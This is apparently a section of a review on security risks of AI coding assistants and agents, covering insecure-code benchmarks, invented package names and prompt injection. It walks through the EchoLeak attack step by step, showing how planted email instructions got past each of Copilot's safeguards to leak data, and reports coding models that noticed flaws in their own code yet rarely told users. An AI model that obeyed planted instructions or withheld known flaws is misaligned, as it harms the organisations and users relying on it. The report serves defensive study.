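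### Tests on real vulnerabilities

Research on this problem goes back to *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021), which tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on scenarios built around high-risk weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies.

Copilot completed short pieces of code, while today's agents write whole modules, run them and correct their own mistakes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of how secure the agents' code is. It uses 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records of flaws in real software and 35 that security experts adapted from their companies' code. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the flawed code and set three tasks, which required an agent to rewrite a function, a whole file or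 a large part of the project. The 450 tasks cover seven programming languages. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of tasks, and the other five did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. Roughly seven in ten of the Claude agent's working solutions contained a vulnerability.

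In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote 33 tests of its own, found and fixed a bug with damaged files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used a file reader's default setting, which lets whoever uploads the file decide what kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the restricted setting and passed every test.

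Success depended heavily on the kind of weakness. These are averages over the six agents:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it | 34.3% |
| Injection | Text from a user runs as a command or database query | 23.9% |
| Access control | Someone sees or changes what they should not | 18.3% |
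| Server-side request forgery | An outsider makes the server contact an address of their choice | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | A reply includes data the program should withhold | 0.7% |

Good coding habits prevent many memory errors, because a careful programmer checks the length of a list even when no one has mentioned attackers. But which data to withhold depends on a policy that the agent cannot find in the code. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, without considering how someone might attack it once it is in use.

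Two features of the benchmark probably lower the scores. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, ranking public flaws by the size of the project and of the repair. Many tasks also come from public projects that the models may have seen in training, so a model may recall the flawed original, which it could not do when writing something new. Experts who read 120 failed attempts found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original code from memory, including the flaw.

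Scores were even lower on an earlier benchmark, first released in December 2025. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 186 features of open-source Python projects that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. "Vibe coding" means describing what you want and accepting the model's code with little review. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, wrote working code for 57.0% of the features and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. In one task, it wrote a password check that returned immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames existed.

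Those models are now old. Kadam ran the same tasks on current agents, which wrote working but insecure code for about 40% of them, only slightly less than Claude 4 Sonnet's 45%. The newer agents may complete more of the remaining tasks securely.

The tasks in Patir, Guo and colleagues' *DUALGAUGE* (2025) contain only a written description of a program, with no existing project. GPT-5 did best among the ten main models that the researchers prompted directly. In Python, 38.6% of its programs worked, 34.5% were secure and 14.8% were both. If the two properties were unrelated, about 13.3% (0.386 × 0.345) would be both, so working programs were only slightly more likely than others to be secure.

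The low share of working programs exaggerates the problem somewhat. In 14 of the 15 functional failures that the researchers examined, the program returned its answer in the wrong form, but the description had not specified the form. Among the security failures they examined, nine of ten in handling input contained a defence that did not cover the attack, so the models seem to have identified that the input needed checking. For example, a program might reject a file path containing "../", which leads out of the permitted folder, but accept the same characters in encoded form.

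### How agents spread existing flaws

Most programmers add to existing projects, so an agent usually has other people's code in front of it. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested how much that code affects the security of what the agent writes. They gave the agent the same task in two versions of each project, which differed only in whether existing code similar to what the agent had to write was secure.

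In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code was insecure than when it was secure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. In another 96 tasks, where the neighbouring programs were unrelated to the one the agent was writing, the gap was 7.8 points. Compared with having no neighbouring programs, insecure ones lowered the share by 3.4 points and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

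The larger effect was measured on only 20 tasks from five projects, and the researchers chose tasks for which similar code existed elsewhere in the project. The size of the effect in everyday work is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear, since all five models they tested did worse when the surrounding code was insecure.

If the company in the invoice example already has pages for orders and refunds, and neither checks who owns the record, an agent that follows their pattern will leave out the check again. The next agent will then have three flawed pages to copy instead of two. Sun and colleagues studied only one such step, so a steady decline over years remains a prediction. They did find that agents copied more when they had more neighbouring programs, at least when the instructions told them to follow the existing style.

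Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. The researchers took code in which three of the models had reproduced the flaw and asked each model whether its own code contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, yet they rarely mentioned it when they first provided the code. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of such cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, about three-quarters of the answers cited a similar, equally vulnerable piece of code. Models' explanations of their own choices are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the experiment's results.

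### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts in Sun and colleagues' secure projects, but its code both worked and was secure in only 24.7% of Wu and colleagues' tasks. Much of the difference comes from how the studies defined success. Sun and colleagues required the project to compile and one known attack to fail, while Wu and colleagues required the code to pass an average of 11 functional tests and 7 security tests.

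Patir and colleagues' results for GPT-5 in Python show how much the counting matters, because all three of these figures describe the same programs:

| What is counted | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Individual security tests passed | 72.7% |
| Programs that passed all their security tests | 34.5% |
| Programs that passed all their security tests and also worked | 14.8% |

If a program has a 73% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has a 39% chance of passing three (0.73³) and a 28% chance of passing four. The second row is therefore roughly consistent with the first. The third is lower still because a program that does nothing can pass every security test. A journalist could accurately report either that GPT-5 passed 73% of security tests or that 15% of its programs were working and secure.

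The method of checking also matters. Wu and colleagues attack the running program, so a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but their tests cannot find flaws nobody thought to test for. A scanner searches the code for dangerous patterns. It covers a lot of code quickly, but it raises false alarms and can miss the flaw in the invoice page, which is caused by a missing line.

The longest series of results comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test. Models get short programming tasks in four languages, each task is designed to invite one of four flaws, and Veracode checks the answers with its own scanner. Constantin's *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (2026) reports that the average pass rate was 55% when the series began in 2025 and 56% in July 2026. In October 2026, Veracode (2026)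 announced a rise to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

The results for each flaw show less progress. The 2025 figures come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the later ones from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

| Flaw | 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 85.6% | 87% | 87.4% |
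| Database injection | 80.4% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (a page runs code that a stranger typed in) | 13.5% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (a stranger's text forges entries in a program's records) | 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

As Vonk points out, these four October figures average about 50%, not 62%, and Veracode does not explain the difference. The company also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the addition of newer models may account for part of the rise. Veracode's announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but the new record of 73% is only one percentage point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier.

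Models improved most at preventing cross-site scripting. According to Vonk, this is because the fix is usually a standard safe function that a model can learn to use by default. Veracode has measured almost no progress on log injection, which a model can prevent only by following a user's text through the whole program.

### Flaws in published code

Every task in these benchmarks involves security, but much ordinary code does not, so studies of real projects give a better idea of how common the flaws are. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 AI-attributed files in public GitHub repositories and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. The true figure could be higher, because scanners miss many flaws, or lower, because some of their warnings are false. People may also have corrected some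 files before publishing them.

Kadam describes two studies that followed projects over time. Liu and colleagues examined AI-written changes in thousands of repositories. Most of the problems they found concerned structure and style, but a substantial share of the problems the changes introduced remained in the latest version. The other study compared projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with projects that had not. The adopters worked faster only for a while, but the increases in scanner warnings and code complexity persisted. This comparison is better evidence that the tool caused the change, although a warning is not necessarily a vulnerability.

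Some flaws have already done harm. Wu and colleagues cite reports of agent-written software that stored secret keys in plain text or had broken login checks, and say that attackers exploited some of it. Such cases are hard to count because a public notice of a vulnerability normally identifies the product and affected versions, but not whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line.

### Would people have done better?

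These benchmarks cannot show whether language models write safer code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had got wrong on the first attempt. The human success rate on those attempts was therefore zero by design, so Claude 4 Sonnet's higher rate of 11.8% does not show that it is the safer programmer.

Kadam cites an experiment by Asare and colleagues with a similar design. They gave Copilot situations in which people had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ code. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the repaired one, though not every time. A fair comparison of programmers and models would give both the same new tasks, without mentioning security, and then attack the programs they wrote.

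Even if models and people made the same number of mistakes per line, a team that used AI to write twice as much code would have twice as many flaws to find, and reviewers may not be able to keep up. Constantin reports that AI now writes roughly half of all committed code, meaning code that programmers have saved to a project's shared record.

Benchmark tasks are chosen to be hard, so Claude Fable 5's score of 25.1% does not mean that three-quarters of AI-written software is vulnerable. The 12.1% figure from public files is probably a better guide to ordinary code. But an attacker needs only one vulnerability, and will look for it in the parts of a program that the benchmarks cover, such as logins and file uploads.

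Language models can find and repair flaws in the code they write, which is the best argument against worrying about insecure first drafts. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, which scans whole projects for vulnerabilities and recommends changes, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. Sun and colleagues found that models identified about 70% of their own flaws when asked. However, the models missed the other 30%, and users who do not know that their code needs a review will not ask for one.

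### What reminders, scanners and AI review change

The easiest remedy is to mention security in the prompt. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of their agents, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Agent | Working, before → after | Working and secure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
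| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the four agents, the one-sentence reminder brought a large improvement with almost no drawback. These agents evidently had security knowledge that they did not use without it. Still, none produced working, secure code for even half of the tasks. Results for server-side request forgery and information exposure remained among the worst, since a general reminder does not specify which addresses to refuse or which data to withhold.

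More specific hints helped Claude 4 Sonnet less. Zhao and colleagues had already given it a general security reminder in their main test. When they also named the type of weakness to avoid, its score for working, secure code rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they instead had it choose the likely weaknesses from a list, the score rose to 14.5%, but the share of features that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. The agent sometimes focused so much on security that it broke the feature.

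When Sun and colleagues told agents not to copy bugs from neighbouring programs, the agents copied fewer bad patterns but also fewer good ones. In the C and C++ projects, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained after a warning or a general reminder. Repairing the old code first looks more promising, because agents follow secure examples without being told to. Secure neighbouring programs alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 9 points.

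Scanning and AI review can catch some of the remaining flaws. Surikov had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 short tasks, ten times in each of two set-ups. In the first, another model reviewed each program and the original model then repaired it, which cut scanner warnings by 42% on average. In the second, the original model also received the scanners' warnings, and the reduction was 57%. But 15% to 22% of the repairs, depending on the model and set-up, introduced a new type of warning.

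The 57% probably overstates how well the method works, because the same scanners supplied the hints and checked the result. Surikov also did not measure whether the repaired programs still worked. When Kadam re-tested published techniques, those meant to improve security reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. Of 66 techniques for improving code in various ways, only one clearly beat the simple method of generating several versions and keeping the one that an automatic checker ranked highest.

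Combining different models could help more. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six agents produced working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. To get the full benefit, someone would have to identify the working, secure version among the six.

A more direct remedy for a flaw like the one in the invoice page is to state the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. The rule then becomes part of what the program should do, and a tester can check it by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice. None of these experiments tested this remedy, and it can only work for rules that somebody remembers to write down.

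## How do invented package names help attackers?

An invented package name becomes dangerous when someone publishes a package under that name. Until then, attempts to install it fail and do no damage.

### How a name becomes a way in

A package is a bundle of ready-made code for a task such as drawing charts or reading PDF files. Most Python programmers get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript programmers use one called npm. To install a package, they type a command containing its name, and the registry sends whatever someone has published under that exact name. Installing a package can run its author's code on the programmer's computer, which often holds passwords and access keys.

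Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). A slopsquatting attacker therefore does not have to contact the victim or tamper with the model.

Attackers were exploiting confusion over package names long before language models. Neupane, Wyss and colleagues (2023) used more than 1,200 documented attacks to sort the methods into 13 categories. The best known, typosquatting, relies on a programmer mistyping a popular name. In slopsquatting, the victim correctly copies a name that was already wrong.

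### The first measurements

The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested whether people would install a package whose name models had invented. Models kept recommending "huggingface-cli", a plausible guess because a real tool has a command with that name, though its package is called something else. Lanyado published an empty package under that name, and another under a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the first had more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. Instructions for an Alibaba research project included installing it. The count doesn't show how many people had followed a model's advice, since someone who knew the command could have guessed the same name.

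*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, was the first large study of invented package names. The researchers generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers counted 205,474 distinct invented names.

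An attacker needs an invented name that the model will produce again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a tool that looks for typing errors would miss most of them.

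### Rates in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave five newer models the same prompts and collected 199,840 answers. The figures here come from the paper's fourth version, published in November 2026, which replaces all earlier versions.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
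| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst in one column and best in the other mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek's open model has a higher share of invented mentions than both Claude models, but its share is close to those of Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. The large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has therefore disappeared in this group. The commercial rates have barely changed since then, though this comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model which packages were needed, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the answers.

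All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered just one of them could reach users of all four companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials, which refer to packages by informal names.

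Earlier versions of the paper compared the names with saved lists of packages from 2025. For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries in November 2026, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if none of the four checks found it. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer to distinguish packages that already existed from invented names that someone later registered.

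These checks, along with stricter rules about what counts as a package name, lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5's mentions of invented packages fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 51 referred to existing packages and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The largest group, 189, came from correct code. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`, and the old method would have counted `cv2` as an invention.

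The correction covers only about 1,157 common import names, so some correct code probably still counts against the models. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) allowed for such differences and found a rate near zero on realistic programming tasks. Their models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Churilov also tested. The results seem to depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In Churilov's data, prompts taken from a programmers' forum produced invented names in 2% to 3% of mentions, and prompts written by a language model did so in about 5%.

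### Does anyone register the names?

Churilov privately sent the list of shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day, he accidentally included it in the project's public files, where it stayed until 7 November. Most of the other invented names never became public, so he could test whether publication had attracted registrations.

By 7 November, people had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%). In a stricter comparison of names with similar length and frequency, they had registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points.

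This is weak evidence that publishing such a list is safe. With groups this small, the study could reliably have detected only an increase from 1% to about 10.5% or more. Few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. An attacker also doesn't need a published list and could make their own, because the model queries for the whole study cost an estimated $1,160.

A registration also doesn't necessarily mean an attack. Of the 25 packages, one contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names, sometimes to keep attackers from using them.

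The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment, though the registries had already removed it. These cases are separate from the 25 later registrations, so the 1% figure understates how often models suggest names that attackers have ever used.

They don't prove that the attackers took the names from a model, since a model may be likely to generate the same names that people are likely to guess or mistype. The records of past malware also include harmless tests. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, researchers seeking rewards accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to a leading public database between October 2024 and January 2025. Thirteen of the 23 names are on npm, which has replaced the packages with its own placeholders, so an outsider cannot simply claim the names again. It is unclear whether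 anyone could reuse the ten on PyPI.

### Cases outside the laboratory

One invented name, "react-codeshift", spread to 237 projects on GitHub without any attacker's involvement. A language model apparently created it by combining the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name appeared in October 2025 in a set of machine-written instruction files for AI agents, which people copied into their projects. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) describes registering the name with a harmless package before anyone else did. After the usual first-day burst of downloads from scanners, the package had one to four downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

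Nobody was harmed, but the case shows a risk that tests of models cannot measure. Once a name is in a file that people copy, it keeps circulating even if no current model would invent it. Human-written documentation can contain the same kind of error. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database tool's official instructions and finding that the package they named did not exist.

There is less evidence of real slopsquatting attacks than some headlines suggest. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a large npm malware campaign. Despite the title, the article says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) covers the same campaign and gives a simpler explanation for many of the names, which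 combine a few recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl". The malware was real, but nobody has shown that the names came from a language model. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports a demonstration in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

### Why the rates do not give a number of victims

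The chance that a package mention leads to a stranger's package depends on which invented names are registered. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names averaged 26 mentions each, while the others averaged fewer than two. An attacker who registered a common name would reach far more people than one who registered a rare name, though each would add only one registration to the count. If about 4% of package mentions are invented and somebody registers 1% of invented names, multiplying the two gives 4 in 10,000 mentions, but that assumes registered names are mentioned as often as the average invented name.

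The number of victims of a malicious package depends on how many relevant requests people make while it is available, how often the model answers with its name, and how many users then install it. Even an accurate count of mentions therefore does not give the number of victims. Suppose people make a million such requests before the registry removes the package, and the name appears in one answer in 10,000, for a total of 100 recommendations. If half of the users install the package, there are 50 victims, but if only one in a hundred does, there is one. Churilov's study gives a rough idea of how often models produce a name on test prompts, but it did not measure installations.

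The models and prompts limit the results too. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The study also left out agents that look up packages before using them. These might invent fewer names, but they may also install a package without a person seeing its name.

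### Defences

Programmers are usually advised to check that a package exists before installing it, which works only until an attacker registers the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that run on a programmer's own computer, using 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to provoke errors. Half of the 179 suspicious recommendations were for packages that already existed on PyPI, so an existence check would have passed them.

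A package that exists is not necessarily malicious. For *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the suspicious names. A model might recommend one of them, "tabula", for extracting tables from PDF files, but the programmer would need `tabula-py`. The "tabula" package on PyPI formats text tables and has not had a release since November 2012. Checking only that a package exists cannot distinguish an attack, a harmless mix-up and the right package.

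Detectors look for other warning signs. Raj and Sahu's detector relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a GitHub page. Hillah and colleagues also consider a package's age and number of releases. On prompts about obscure or made-up software, their method raised ten warnings that an existence check would have missed, all about the same two packages. It gave each warning a probability of only about 30%, and the researchers did not conclude that either package was malicious. Such warnings justify a manual review, but a company that blocked every package like these would also block many legitimate new projects. An attacker could also add a GitHub link or wait a few months for the package to look established.

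Developers can instead make models invent fewer names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval cut the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. Several methods that changed how the models choose tokens raised the rate. Spracklen and colleagues achieved a larger reduction by retraining one DeepSeek model, whose rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. However, the share of programming problems it solved on its first attempt also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring package names as the model generates them. If such a system accepts every registered name as valid, it will still let through an invented name that an attacker has registered.

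Registries can reserve names so that outsiders cannot publish under them. Lanyado found that many invented package names for Microsoft's .NET platform were useless to attackers because they began with reserved prefixes. Reserving all 104 shared names would cover 42% of the invented mentions in Churilov's data. But there are thousands of other invented names, and new models will probably invent different ones.

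The strongest protection for an organisation is to allow only packages that it has approved, because an attacker who publishes a package to npm cannot add it to the organisation's list. Spracklen and colleagues object that such lists are blunt and need constant updating. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a bank than for a student working alone. The list protects the bank only if whoever approves a new package checks that it is the right one, not merely that it exists.

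## What new weaknesses appear when a model is connected to data and tools?

A company can decide which software packages its programmers install, but anyone who has the address can send text to an assistant that reads the company's email. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. If the assistant can also search private files or send messages, those instructions may affect how it does so.

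### Why models confuse instructions with data

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. The employer's software writes a prompt that tells the model to judge whether the applicant meets the requirements, then adds the applicant's CV. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. A human reader wouldn't see that line, but the model receives it like any other text and may approve the CV. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025.

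Database injection, also called SQL injection, looks similar. A website that looks up customers by name may build its database command by inserting whatever the visitor typed into it. A visitor who types database code instead of a name can then change the command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to look up.

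A language model has no such blank. The instruction and the CV form one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from all of it. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, so they make the model less likely to follow the hidden line but cannot rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that database injection can be. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission the same month.

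Users often want a model to follow instructions in the material it reads. If a manager emails a list of corrections to a report, an employee may ask the assistant to make them. A rule against following any instruction in an email would block these corrections along with malicious instructions.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In an ordinary "confused deputy" flaw, an attacker tricks a more privileged program into doing something the attacker is not allowed to do. Programmers can fix that flaw in ordinary programs, but he argues that they cannot fully fix it in a language model. He worries that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as database injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but which peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common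 software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's private data. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they have access to. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

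1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

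The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything, but it works only if the employee uses Copilot. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps, and the attack worked only because the researchers found a gap in every one. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed this email's wording. A filter removed links to outside websites, but not if they were written in a certain way. Another rule blocked images from unapproved websites but allowed requests to Microsoft's own services, one of which would fetch an outside address on request.

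Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not need to act. It reported no known exploitation against customers. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces a 14 June assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists exploitation as "none" and technical impact as "total". A lack of complaints would prove little, because victims could easily have missed the attack, but Microsoft ran the servers and was better placed to check.

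Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that extracted data from an AI system in commercial use. But the programmer Willison (2025) says he had already seen the basic attack in a dozen products, where the victim had to click on a link. This kind of theft requires all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

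A related attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that an email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded every time in repeated tests. The agent sent the data from its own servers, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might not have detected the theft.

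### Leaks that need no attacker

Data can also leak without anyone intending harm, most simply when an employee pastes it into an outside service. If a police officer asks a public chatbot to tidy up a witness statement, the witness's name and address leave the force's systems. The provider may store the text or use it for training, depending on its terms. Employers cannot easily count such leaks because they do not see what staff do on their own phones.

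An assistant connected to an organisation's internal files can leak data to employees who should not see it. For example, a manager might have saved a list of disciplinary cases in a folder that all staff could open, where nobody came across it for years. When an employee asks the new assistant about a colleague, it finds the list and quotes from it. The assistant has broken no access rule, since the employee always had permission to open the file, but it has made the file easy to find. The remedy is to correct the folder's permissions, preferably before connecting the assistant.

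The research review *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that malicious users can extract private documents from a retrieval system by asking it questions, and that the numerical index used to search the documents can itself reveal sensitive information.

Models can also repeat their training text, which researchers call memorisation. If a passage appears often enough in that text, the most likely continuation is an exact copy of what came next. Recent models still do this, as the tests with state-media phrases and public code showed. A model could repeat a phone number or password from its training text in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company removes duplicates from its training data, which should reduce memorisation. OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information.

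Memorisation is a particular concern for an organisation that trains a model on its own files. The trained model does not check users' permissions, so anyone who can use it might get it to repeat something from a file they are not allowed to open. A retrieval system can check each user's permissions before adding a document to the prompt.

Agents can also leak data by sending the wrong information to the wrong person while carrying out an honest request. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed data improperly in 14.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 4.3%. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

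OpenAI also tested a policy that specifies when the model should ask the user for approval. It cut Sol's rate of improper disclosure to 8.8% but left Astra's almost unchanged, at 4.5%. The policy was much more effective at preventing unauthorised transactions, cutting Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. A likely reason is that a payment obviously calls for approval, while attaching the wrong file looks like routine work.

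### How often do injections succeed?

Developers have made models much more resistant to prompt injection, mainly through training. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trains its models to resist its attacks while still completing the user's task. When OpenAI placed attacks in material the models read, resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At OpenAI's rates, about 38 of those emails would succeed against Sol and two against Astra. These figures are only illustrative because, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes, such percentages measure success in a company's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

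The security company Gray Swan runs a test that it developed with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. The test uses about 1,800 attacks that people devised in public competitions, and measures how often at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra after 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic reports 0.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. Most of the models from other companies that Anthropic lists fall between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts.

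For Astra to reach 8.5% after 15 attempts, the average attempt must succeed at least 0.57% of the time (8.5 ÷ 15). That is more than twice Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's own test. One probable reason is that Astra trained against the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI used to test it.

Scores on the Gray Swan test also depend on which attacks it includes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 when the model came out. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The company had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

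Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate for prompt injection into a high one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025 a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰), and in a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

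Those attackers used a fixed set of attacks, whereas a more realistic opponent changes the attack after each failure. For Anthropic, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The models below all used extended reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with probes |
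|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% → 12.8% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
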